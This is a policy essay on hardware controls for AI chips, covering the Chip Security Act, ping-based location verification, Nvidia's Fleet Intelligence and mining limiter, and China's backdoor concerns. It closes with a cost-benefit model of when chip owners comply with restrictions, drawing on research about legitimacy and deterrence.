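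In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining, and the next month Nvidia dropped its mining limiter after about 20 months of use. The limiter is the nearest precedent for an AI chip that recognises a forbidden calculation, as a flexHEG might. Its task was easy because it only had to detect a single well-known calculation that games never use, yet miners still recovered nearly all the lost speed in 15 months. A sealed device would be harder to defeat, but people would also have much more to gain from defeating it.

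### The Chip Security Act

The dispute over AI chips began with smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have got around the rules by buying them through companies in other countries. In May 2025 Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, and Senator Tom Cotton led it in the Senate. The bill's original text (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips.

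Satellite navigation would be a poor way to do this. The signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, and an owner could fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a Washington think tank, instead favoured measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. This method, usually called ping-based verification, has three steps:

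1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a private key built into its hardware and sends it back. As ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes, the signature shows that the reply came from a genuine chip and not from software imitating one.
3. The server measures the round trip and calculates the farthest away the chip could be.

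Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is.

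A slow network has the same effect as a deliberate delay, so an honest owner could fail the test. The test also relies on the key staying inside the chip. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building or the person using the chip.

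None of this requires a chip to stop working, but people associated the bill with kill switches from the start. The headline of Zuhair's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce Chip Security Act*, on the hardware site Wccftech, listed a kill switch as a possible measure. The association had some basis, because the 2025 bill also called for the Commerce Department to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips work.

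### China summons Nvidia

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to comply with American limits on sales to China. The US government effectively blocked those sales in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoor" security risks. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chips to be tracked, and American experts who had said that Nvidia could already locate chips and shut them down remotely.

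China published no evidence of a backdoor, but its suspicion of American tracking had some basis. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that US officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The devices were not in the chips themselves.

Nvidia replied on 5 August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company denied that its chips had any of these and argued that they never should. It was responding both to the Chinese regulator and to American policymakers, some of whom wanted the government to require such controls.

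The post mainly argued that a built-in kill switch would be a security risk, because a hacker who gained control of it could disable the Nvidia chips in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. It compared building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

Nvidia's example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government kept copies of the keys so that investigators could listen in. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after hearing a description of it. Few people bought phones that used it, and the government gave up within a few years. The Clipper chip supports Nvidia's point about public trust better than its point about hackers. The chip's best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze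 found in 1994, let users keep the encryption while locking the government out.

The security argument is strong against a remote off switch, because one mistake or theft could affect every chip at once. It is weaker against a location check, because someone who broke into a landmark server couldn't use the check itself to turn chips off. They might still falsify results or learn where data centres are, which would matter to a military customer.

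### From optional software to a condition of sale

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, free, optional monitoring software for its customers. It shows owners the location and health of their graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. It also uses cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with them. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

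Three months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's own product suggests that tracking is feasible when the customer is willing and has an internet connection. The objection is more reasonable for a rule covering every exporter, including those whose customers keep their data centres offline for security.

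Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review, in a report published on 12 November 2026, that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster admitted that "they never put anything in writing", and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

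Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would be modest evidence. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that buy GPUs and rent out their computing power. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia now described the software as a secure tool for verifying the location of customers' products for US export compliance. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

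Nvidia was under heavy political pressure when it made the announcement, so its change of policy doesn't show that it had come to favor tracking. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just returned to the job after resigning over reports of a relationship with a technology executive whom US officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Three days later, Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

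Before the announcement, owners were using Fleet Intelligence on a little over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia sells millions of these a year, so voluntary use was low, even though the software was free and useful to owners. The software was less than a year old, and large cloud companies have their own monitoring tools.

Martin also interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that new American export rules were "vilifying an entire region" and slowing down honest customers. But he said that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help get those customers approved, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". This is the opinion of one seller, whose company doesn't run the chips itself, but it suggests that buyers may accept such software as a condition of getting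 them.

Neoclouds have little bargaining power with Nvidia. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that neoclouds have to tell Nvidia who their customers are, and that Nvidia can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. These terms could help Nvidia commercially as well as helping the US government, because a supplier that knows who its customers sell to can decide which neoclouds grow.

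### What Congress has done

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. But the legislative history reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0. The legislative history is the better evidence, but the bill had support from both parties either way.

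The vote was unanimous partly because the bill had become milder. The House Rules Committee's July draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), already let exporters use inspections or company certifications instead of pings. By March the deadline for the rule had doubled to a year. Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill's aim, suspects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that industry pressure caused the delay. Rehman also points out that owners who knew when a "periodic" inspection was coming could move smuggled chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by arriving at short notice.

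Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July the Senate's draft was set to include it, despite "significant opposition in the tech industry" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the bill and two related ones on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include all three bills in the defence act but hadn't released its final text, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

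### What the bill would and wouldn't require

The fullest recent version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June. The final text may differ. In the June version, the Commerce Department would study the options, report to Congress within 210 days, and issue a final rule within a year. Exported AI chips would then need a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether anyone has illegally diverted them. It could be:

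- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips
- pings between the chip and a landmark server
- another method, or a combination, that the department finds convincing

The department could choose different methods for different regions and companies. Companies might have to report a failed check after a reasonable time to fix the problem.

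The bill wouldn't apply to chips in the United States or to products that aren't designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards. It doesn't direct the department to require physical changes to the hardware for location checks, but it doesn't expressly forbid that. The department could waive the requirements if they put American chipmakers at too great a disadvantage.

Supporters go further and say the bill rules out kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that it "explicitly forbids" them. But the clause they rely on says only that the bill doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require one. It doesn't stop a chipmaker from adding one, and it leaves the government's other export-control powers unchanged.

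The CAIS Action Fund also stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are. That is true of the routine checks, but the bill would also let the Commerce Department verify a chip's location and ownership itself and keep a register of each exported chip's location and user.

Opponents also have reason to watch the bill's later stages. Within two years, and then annually for three more, the department would have to consider stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips, and it could require any it found appropriate. Under the same part of the bill, it would have to examine whether each method would slow the chips or create new security holes, and prioritize reducing cybersecurity and confidentiality risks. Those are serious safeguards, though the department would judge its own compliance.

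### Protection or intrusion?

Each side compares location checks to something people already like or dislike. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the bill would "make it harder to steal from us", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). This makes the check sound like a phone's anti-theft lock. But a smuggler has usually paid for the chips, and "us" means the United States, not the chips' owner. Owners would get some protection from ordinary theft, and Huizenga's text mentions better inventory management as a possible benefit, but these benefits aren't why Congress wants the checks.

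The Chinese regulator described tracking and remote shutdown together as backdoor risks. Nvidia's slogan also groups backdoors, kill switches and spyware, though they are different things. A backdoor is a hidden way in, a kill switch turns a device off, and spyware collects information without the user's knowledge. A location check that the owner knows about is none of these, but it could still be intrusive, because an owner who can't refuse to share the chip's location loses some privacy.

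Nvidia's contrast between "smart software tools" and "dangerous hardware traps" is more useful, but it conflates where a control is located, whether the owner can refuse it, and whether it can stop the chip.

| Control | Where it is | Can the owner refuse it? | Can it slow or stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Chip, firmware and driver | No | Yes, but only for mining |
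| Fleet Intelligence as Nvidia launched it | Software | Yes | No |
| Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the US | Software | Only by giving up Nvidia's chips | No |
| Pings under the Chip Security Act | Software or firmware, using a key in the chip | No, if the US government requires them | No |
| The kill switch that Nvidia opposes | Hardware | No | Yes |

Fleet Intelligence didn't stay optional, even though it is software. In 2025 Nvidia had praised tools that work with "the user's knowledge and consent". A neocloud will know about the software and agree to it, but only because it needs the chips. Schoen made a similar point about computer owners under pressure to attest. Nvidia had also built a limiter that owners couldn't remove into its own gaming cards, four years before it called hard-coded controls "always a bad idea". The limiter was public and nobody could trigger it remotely,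 so it was much less dangerous than the switch Nvidia was criticising. Still, Nvidia seems to object less to restricting owners than to letting someone else control the restrictions.

Phone locks don't fit Nvidia's contrast neatly either. In its post, Nvidia rejected the comparison with "find my phone", arguing that users control such features. Activation Lock depends on Apple's servers, and California requires phones to come with a lock of that kind, but owners can turn it off. AI chip owners might accept a similar lock, even one built into hardware, if they held the password.

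### What Chinese buyers did

Chinese companies bought very few H20s after the summons. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. Chinese officials had discouraged H20 orders in August, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that customers refused the chips because they thought they might have a backdoor. In September, officials also told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported that month that some of those companies still wanted Nvidia's products.

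The government also wanted to build up Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and had a trade dispute with the United States to negotiate, so fear of backdoors may not have been its main motive. In January 2026, six months after the summons, it let three of China's largest technology companies buy Nvidia's more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Washington Examiner. That approval would have been odd if officials had firmly believed that Nvidia's chips contained a remote off switch.

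Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 under licence in China and told investors to expect no revenue there. It still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in its latest reported quarter, according to Faisal.

Other Chinese companies found ways to use the restricted chips, by getting smuggled ones or renting computing power from data centres abroad. A location check would not stop rentals, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be. The US government closed much of that gap in November 2026 by requiring a licence for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

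The smuggling and rentals show strong demand for American chips, even among buyers who had heard their own government's warnings. But this demand isn't evidence that these buyers would accept a tracking device, since people who buy smuggled chips have good reason to avoid one.

### Why export controls are an imperfect guide to safety rules

The Chip Security Act has been popular in Congress partly because it is aimed at a foreign rival. Scott opened the December hearing by saying that profit must never come before patriotism. A rule limiting what American companies could do with chips in their own data centres would lack that advantage, and the bill was written to exempt chips inside the United States.

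The bill also requires much less of a chip than a safety rule might. The chip would have to answer a ping a few times a day at most, without interrupting its work, whereas a chip that blocked the training of a model could cost its owner millions of dollars. Even this lighter requirement took more than a year and a half to get this far, and Congress weakened it along the way.

Export controls target smugglers, who hide from the authorities and buy through front companies, whereas a safety rule would target the largest AI developers, which are well known and have long-term relationships with chipmakers and regulators. Inspectors could visit these developers, so a safety rule might rely less on the hardware. But the developers buy enough chips to have influence over Nvidia, and some design their own, so they could resist terms that a neocloud in Malaysia has to accept.

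China's reaction may be the most relevant to future chip controls. Its regulator summoned Nvidia over controls that existed only in a bill and in experts' statements, which suggests that foreign governments will judge American chips by what they think Washington could make the chips do. A safety rule that could actually stop a chip would give those governments a stronger reason to object, unless they shared control over it. It would also help Chinese companies trying to replace Nvidia.

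## What does acceptance predict about compliance?

Owners' acceptance of a restriction predicts well whether they will leave it in place when they could remove it easily without being noticed. It predicts much less well what a cloud company will do if its chips resist tampering and send reports to a regulator. That company may comply with a rule it dislikes, though the rule still depends on voters who support it and employees willing to report violations.

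A restriction can fail in four ways:

- Owners avoid buying the device, as most people did with phones that used the Clipper chip.
- Owners disable the restriction, as many drivers did with the seat-belt interlock.
- Owners trade in older or foreign devices without it, as miners did with graphics cards that predated Nvidia's limiter.
- Owners get the rule repealed, as American drivers did with the interlock mandate in 1974.

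Owners who dislike a restriction will probably respond in whatever way is easiest, so a stronger lock may lead to more lobbying rather than more acceptance.

### A simple model of bypassing

Suppose an owner is deciding whether to bypass a restriction on a device they already have. Let *C* be what the restriction costs the owner in lost uses, delay and annoyance, and *B* its private benefit to the owner, such as protection from theft. Let *K* be the cost of bypassing it, *p* the chance of getting caught, and *F* the penalty. Bypassing saves the owner *C*, but the owner loses *B*, pays *K* and risks an average penalty of *p* × *F*. The owner therefore leaves the restriction in place when

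*C* ≤ *B* + *K* + *pF*.

These invented figures, in dollars per device, show how the model works:

| Device | *C* | *B* | *K* | *p* | *F* | *B* + *K* + *pF* | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with an anti-theft lock | 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Leaves it on |
| Copy-protected film player | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 20.10 | Bypasses it |
| AI accelerator in a large data centre | 30,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 100,000 | 57,000 | Leaves it on |

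The phone's owner can legally turn off the lock for free, so whether it stays on depends only on the owner's view of it. If the lock caused more than $30 of trouble, the owner would switch it off.

The owner of the film player badly wants to make copies. A viewer who only watches films at home might put *C* at $10, which is not enough to justify the trouble of finding and running a cracking tool. Many people can therefore dislike copy protection, or at least get nothing from it, and never bypass it.

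A company runs a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, which are chips designed for AI work. A restriction on the chips prevents a training run that would be worth $300 million to the company, or $30,000 per accelerator, and the fine for bypassing it is $1 billion. The restriction costs the company 15 times what it gains from it, but the company still complies because a fine is likely. If the chance of getting caught fell to 10%, bypassing the restriction would have an expected cost of only $17,000 per accelerator, so the company would bypass it. The company breaks even when the chance of getting caught is 23%.

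Tamper resistance can make up for weak detection. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the company would still comply if bypassing the restriction cost $18,000 per accelerator instead of $5,000. But that cost can fall sharply if somebody publishes an easy method, as happened with the mining limiter. The cost is more likely to stay high if an attacker has to open every chip.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare a chip that blocks a forbidden training run to an employer who withholds tax before paying wages, and a later check of the chip's records to a tax audit. They want both blocks and checks, because people are more likely to get around enforcement secretly if there are no checks. In the model, a block raises *K* and checks raise *p*.

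Neither of these stops an owner from buying a different chip. The company would pay up to *C* − *B*, or $28,000, more per accelerator for an equally good chip without the restriction. Across the data centre that comes to $280 million, which is also the most the company should spend on lobbying that was certain to repeal the rule. Stronger tamper resistance doesn't reduce either figure. A government can penalise companies for using unrestricted chips, but only if it can find them.

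The public owns the phones and film players, so its opinion of the restriction largely determines *C* and *B*. Its opinion also matters for the accelerators, which it doesn't own, because it elects the legislators who set the fine and fund the inspectors.

### Do people obey because they fear punishment?

The model assumes that owners weigh costs and benefits. Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale Law School, argues that people often obey because they think an authority is entitled to make the rule, a belief researchers call legitimacy. Legitimacy would add another term to the right-hand side of the model, and unlike a fine, it encourages compliance even when nobody is watching.

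Tyler (2009), in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, reviews several studies that compare legitimacy with deterrence, the fear of punishment. In one, interviewers asked 1,653 New Yorkers how often they obeyed various laws, how legitimate they considered the police, and how likely they thought they were to get caught. Legitimacy predicted obedience at least as well as the perceived risk of getting caught, and it was more than twice as important as that risk in predicting whether people voluntarily helped the police.

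People may not report their own lawbreaking honestly, so another study used police records to track Australians arrested for drunk driving. Over the next two years, police rearrested 3.3% of those who saw the law as highly legitimate and 15.6% of those who didn't. In a survey of 540 corporate bankers, legitimacy was also the main predictor of whether they followed workplace rules.

These findings linking legitimacy to obedience are correlations, and law-abiding people may be more inclined to respect authority. In Tyler's original survey of 1,575 people in Chicago, the correlation was a modest 0.22. The estimated effect of legitimacy shrank by 70% once the analysis accounted for perceived risk and other factors.

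Later tests support part of Tyler's theory. A 2019 meta-analysis of 64 studies found that people who considered the authorities legitimate obeyed the law more, including in studies that followed the same people over time. But Tyler also argues that authorities can earn legitimacy by treating people fairly, such as by listening to them and explaining decisions, and that this makes people more law-abiding. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, concluded that research had not shown that fair treatment by the police increases obedience. *The limits of procedural justice* likewise finds plenty of evidence that fairness and legitimacy are correlated, but little that deliberate efforts to be fair will substantially increase public cooperation. A chip regulator has other reasons to treat owners fairly, but shouldn't count on fairness alone to make them comply.

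The balance between legitimacy and deterrence also depends on the rule. Researchers in Germany asked 496 people how likely they would be to commit six minor offences, and varied the chance of getting caught for two of them. Legitimacy and the chance of getting caught independently affected their answers. Legitimacy mattered more than usual for illegal downloading and less for speeding. The offences were hypothetical and the researchers hadn't predicted these differences, but the downloading result is consistent with some people's objection to copy protection on principle.

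Tax authorities have tested moral appeals against threats by randomly choosing which taxpayers receive which letter. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) pooled the results of dozens of such trials. About 25% of the taxpayers who received no letter complied. This figure is low because many of the trials involved people who were already late. A simple reminder raised compliance by 2.7 percentage points. Compared with the reminder alone, an appeal to morality, social norms or the value of public services raised compliance by a further 1.4 points, and a warning about audits or fines raised it by a further 3.2.

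Warnings about punishment therefore worked better than moral appeals, but neither had much effect. A single letter may change people's beliefs about audits more easily than their beliefs about right and wrong, so the trials don't show that legitimacy is unimportant. Antinyan and Asatryan also found signs of selective reporting, which may have inflated the estimated effects.

### Likely punishment works better than harsh punishment

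People seem to respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment, although in the model a 10% chance of a $500,000 fine has the same effect as a 50% chance of a $100,000 fine. In a meta-analysis of 40 studies, lawbreaking had a correlation of −0.33 with the chance of getting caught and only −0.03 with the severity of the punishment.

Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, agrees that certainty matters most and severity least, and calls the overall effect of deterrence weak. He cites the criminologist Raymond Paternoster's suggestion that people largely ignore a risk below about 30%. If that were true of the company with the data centre, the break-even chance of 23% would be too low to influence it. But a company with lawyers and accountants may take small risks more seriously than a burglar does, and deterrence works better for offences committed for money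 than for those committed in anger.

Exaggerating the risk of being caught works only for a while. When the authorities publicised a crackdown on drunk driving, offences fell, then returned to their old level as drivers learned that police still caught few people. False claims that a chip can detect forbidden work would probably lose their effect in the same way.

Penalties can also weaken people's sense of obligation. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who picked up their children late, more parents were late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could pay for. An AI company might also treat a fine for an oversized training run as a price. Authorities that rely only on the threat of penalties also have to maintain that threat indefinitely. Tyler cites newer evidence that authorities can avoid undermining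 their legitimacy if they impose penalties through fair procedures.

### When checking can replace willingness

The best evidence that authorities with good information can get unwilling people to comply comes from Danish taxpayers. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) studied more than 40,000 of them, half of whom tax officials had chosen at random for a thorough audit. The evasion rate was 0.3% for income that an employer or another third party also reported, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was low because third parties reported 95% of all income. NBER's summary of the study, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes this more to the difficulty of cheating than to taxpayers' moral reluctance.

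The researchers couldn't randomly decide who earned which kind of income, and people who choose self-employment may be more willing to cheat. But the gap is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it. The following year, the researchers sent randomly chosen taxpayers a letter threatening an audit. These people reported more income, especially when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit.

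A signed report from an AI chip could do the same job as an employer's report to the tax office. The regulator would no longer have to rely on the company's own account of its training runs. This works only if the company can't alter the report and the regulator knows about the chip. Chips in a hidden data centre would escape the check, like cash wages that no employer reports.

Large companies also respond to penalties imposed on others. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their water pollution monthly and were inspected about once a year. An additional fine on one mill reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds over the next year. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal warnings and orders without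 a fine had no detectable effect.

The mills measured their own pollution, so some of the improvement could reflect dishonest reporting. Shimshack and Ward checked whether reported violations changed when an inspector was present and found no significant difference.

Other research on companies is less encouraging. *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016) pooled 58 studies of corporate crime. Among approaches used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and that result was inconsistent. Laws and punishments alone had no significant effect. The fines on paper mills may have worked so well because regular reports and inspections had already made violations easy to find.

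### What different holders of AI chips would do

Large cloud companies have the most to lose from bypassing a restriction. Regulators know where their data centres are, and could fine them or cut off their supply of chips. A bypass would also need help from engineers, any of whom could report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends whistleblower programmes partly because they need little new technology, but cautions that they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the company. Employees' opinions of the rule may therefore matter more than their managers'. The New York survey supports this, since legitimacy was especially important for voluntary help.

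These companies can also afford to lobby, and some can design their own chips. Governments could reduce the pressure by offering rewards, such as faster export licences for companies that use restricted chips. This would raise *B*. Tyler points out that in workplaces, incentives generally influence behaviour more than penalties do.

Cloud customers can't open the enclosure of a chip in someone else's building, so *K* is very high for physical attacks. It is lower for deception, because a customer could split a forbidden job among several accounts or providers, or use a false name. But an honest customer who finds the rule inconvenient can more easily rent from a company in a country that doesn't enforce it. Few people who rented cars with seat-belt interlocks disconnected them, but those renters couldn't easily rent the same car without an interlock.

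*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats well-resourced states as the main threat because they can employ skilled engineers to attack chips in secret and don't have to fear their own courts. The penalty for a state is what other countries would do if they found out, such as imposing sanctions or abandoning the agreement. The risk that a rival could use the restriction against the state adds to *C* even if the rule never blocks anything, so a share in control over the rules could do more than a larger penalty to keep the state compliant.

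Whether owners of consumer graphics cards comply with a restriction depends almost entirely on whether they accept it. Suppose there are 10 million restricted cards, inspectors can check 1,000 owners a year, and the fine is $10,000. An owner who bypasses the restriction has a 0.01% chance of being caught each year, so the average penalty is $1 a year. Once somebody publishes a free bypass, only the owner's opinion of the restriction would discourage them from using it. Most owners would still not bother to bypass a restriction that never affected them, just as they leave alone the one that stops photocopiers from copying banknotes.

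| Holder | Likeliest response to an unwelcome restriction | Evidence that would overturn this prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies | Leave it on and lobby for weaker rules | Surprise inspections find as many violations where chips send reports that owners can't alter as where companies report for themselves |
| Cloud customers | Leave the hardware alone but move work to a less restricted provider | Customers stay even though an unrestricted provider offers the same service at the same price |
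| States | Refuse chips that a rival controls, or use them while developing their own | A state with no say over the rules keeps using the chips for sensitive work after it has equally good ones of its own |
| Owners of consumer graphics cards | Bypass it if it blocks something they do, and otherwise ignore it | Most owners who lost a use they valued still have the restriction on a year after a free bypass appears |

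### Does it matter if only a few owners refuse?

If a few large companies own most of the relevant chips, regulators don't need millions of people to accept a restriction. They can inspect every company, and a fine on one may deter the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly argues that when export controls keep AI chips concentrated in a few countries, fewer governments have to take part in an agreement.

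The opposing argument is that the few who refuse may do the most harm. A river can usually survive an occasional violation by a paper mill, but one dangerous AI model might cause a catastrophe. In an average month, a little over 2% of the mills were in violation, but 99 of the 217 broke their limits at least once in nine years. If 20 AI companies each had an independent 2% chance of breaking a training limit in any month, the chance of a year without a violation would be less than 1%.

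AI companies might comply much better than the mills did, whose regulators punished few of the violations they detected. But the calculation shows that ordinary corporate compliance would not be enough for this purpose. Regulators would need to detect almost every violation, ideally before the training run finished.

The most dangerous violators might also be missing from the regulator's list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several data centres with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Someone hiding a forbidden run would have good reason to split it up this way, even if training took longer. Regulators might then have to monitor fairly small data centres, so they would need more owners to cooperate.

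As training methods improved, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, so it would cover still more owners. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, a run that takes 9,000 chips today would take 1,000 in two years.

For now, the argument from a small number of owners is fairly convincing for limits on the largest training runs, as long as those runs need thousands of chips and regulators can find nearly all of them. It is much weaker for misuse that needs only a few chips, where mass acceptance would matter a great deal but still wouldn't be enough. If the owners of 99% of those 10 million graphics cards left the restriction on, the other 100,000 cards could still do the work it was meant to prevent. Keeping dangerous models off consumer cards would probably achieve more than trying to persuade the last 1% of owners.
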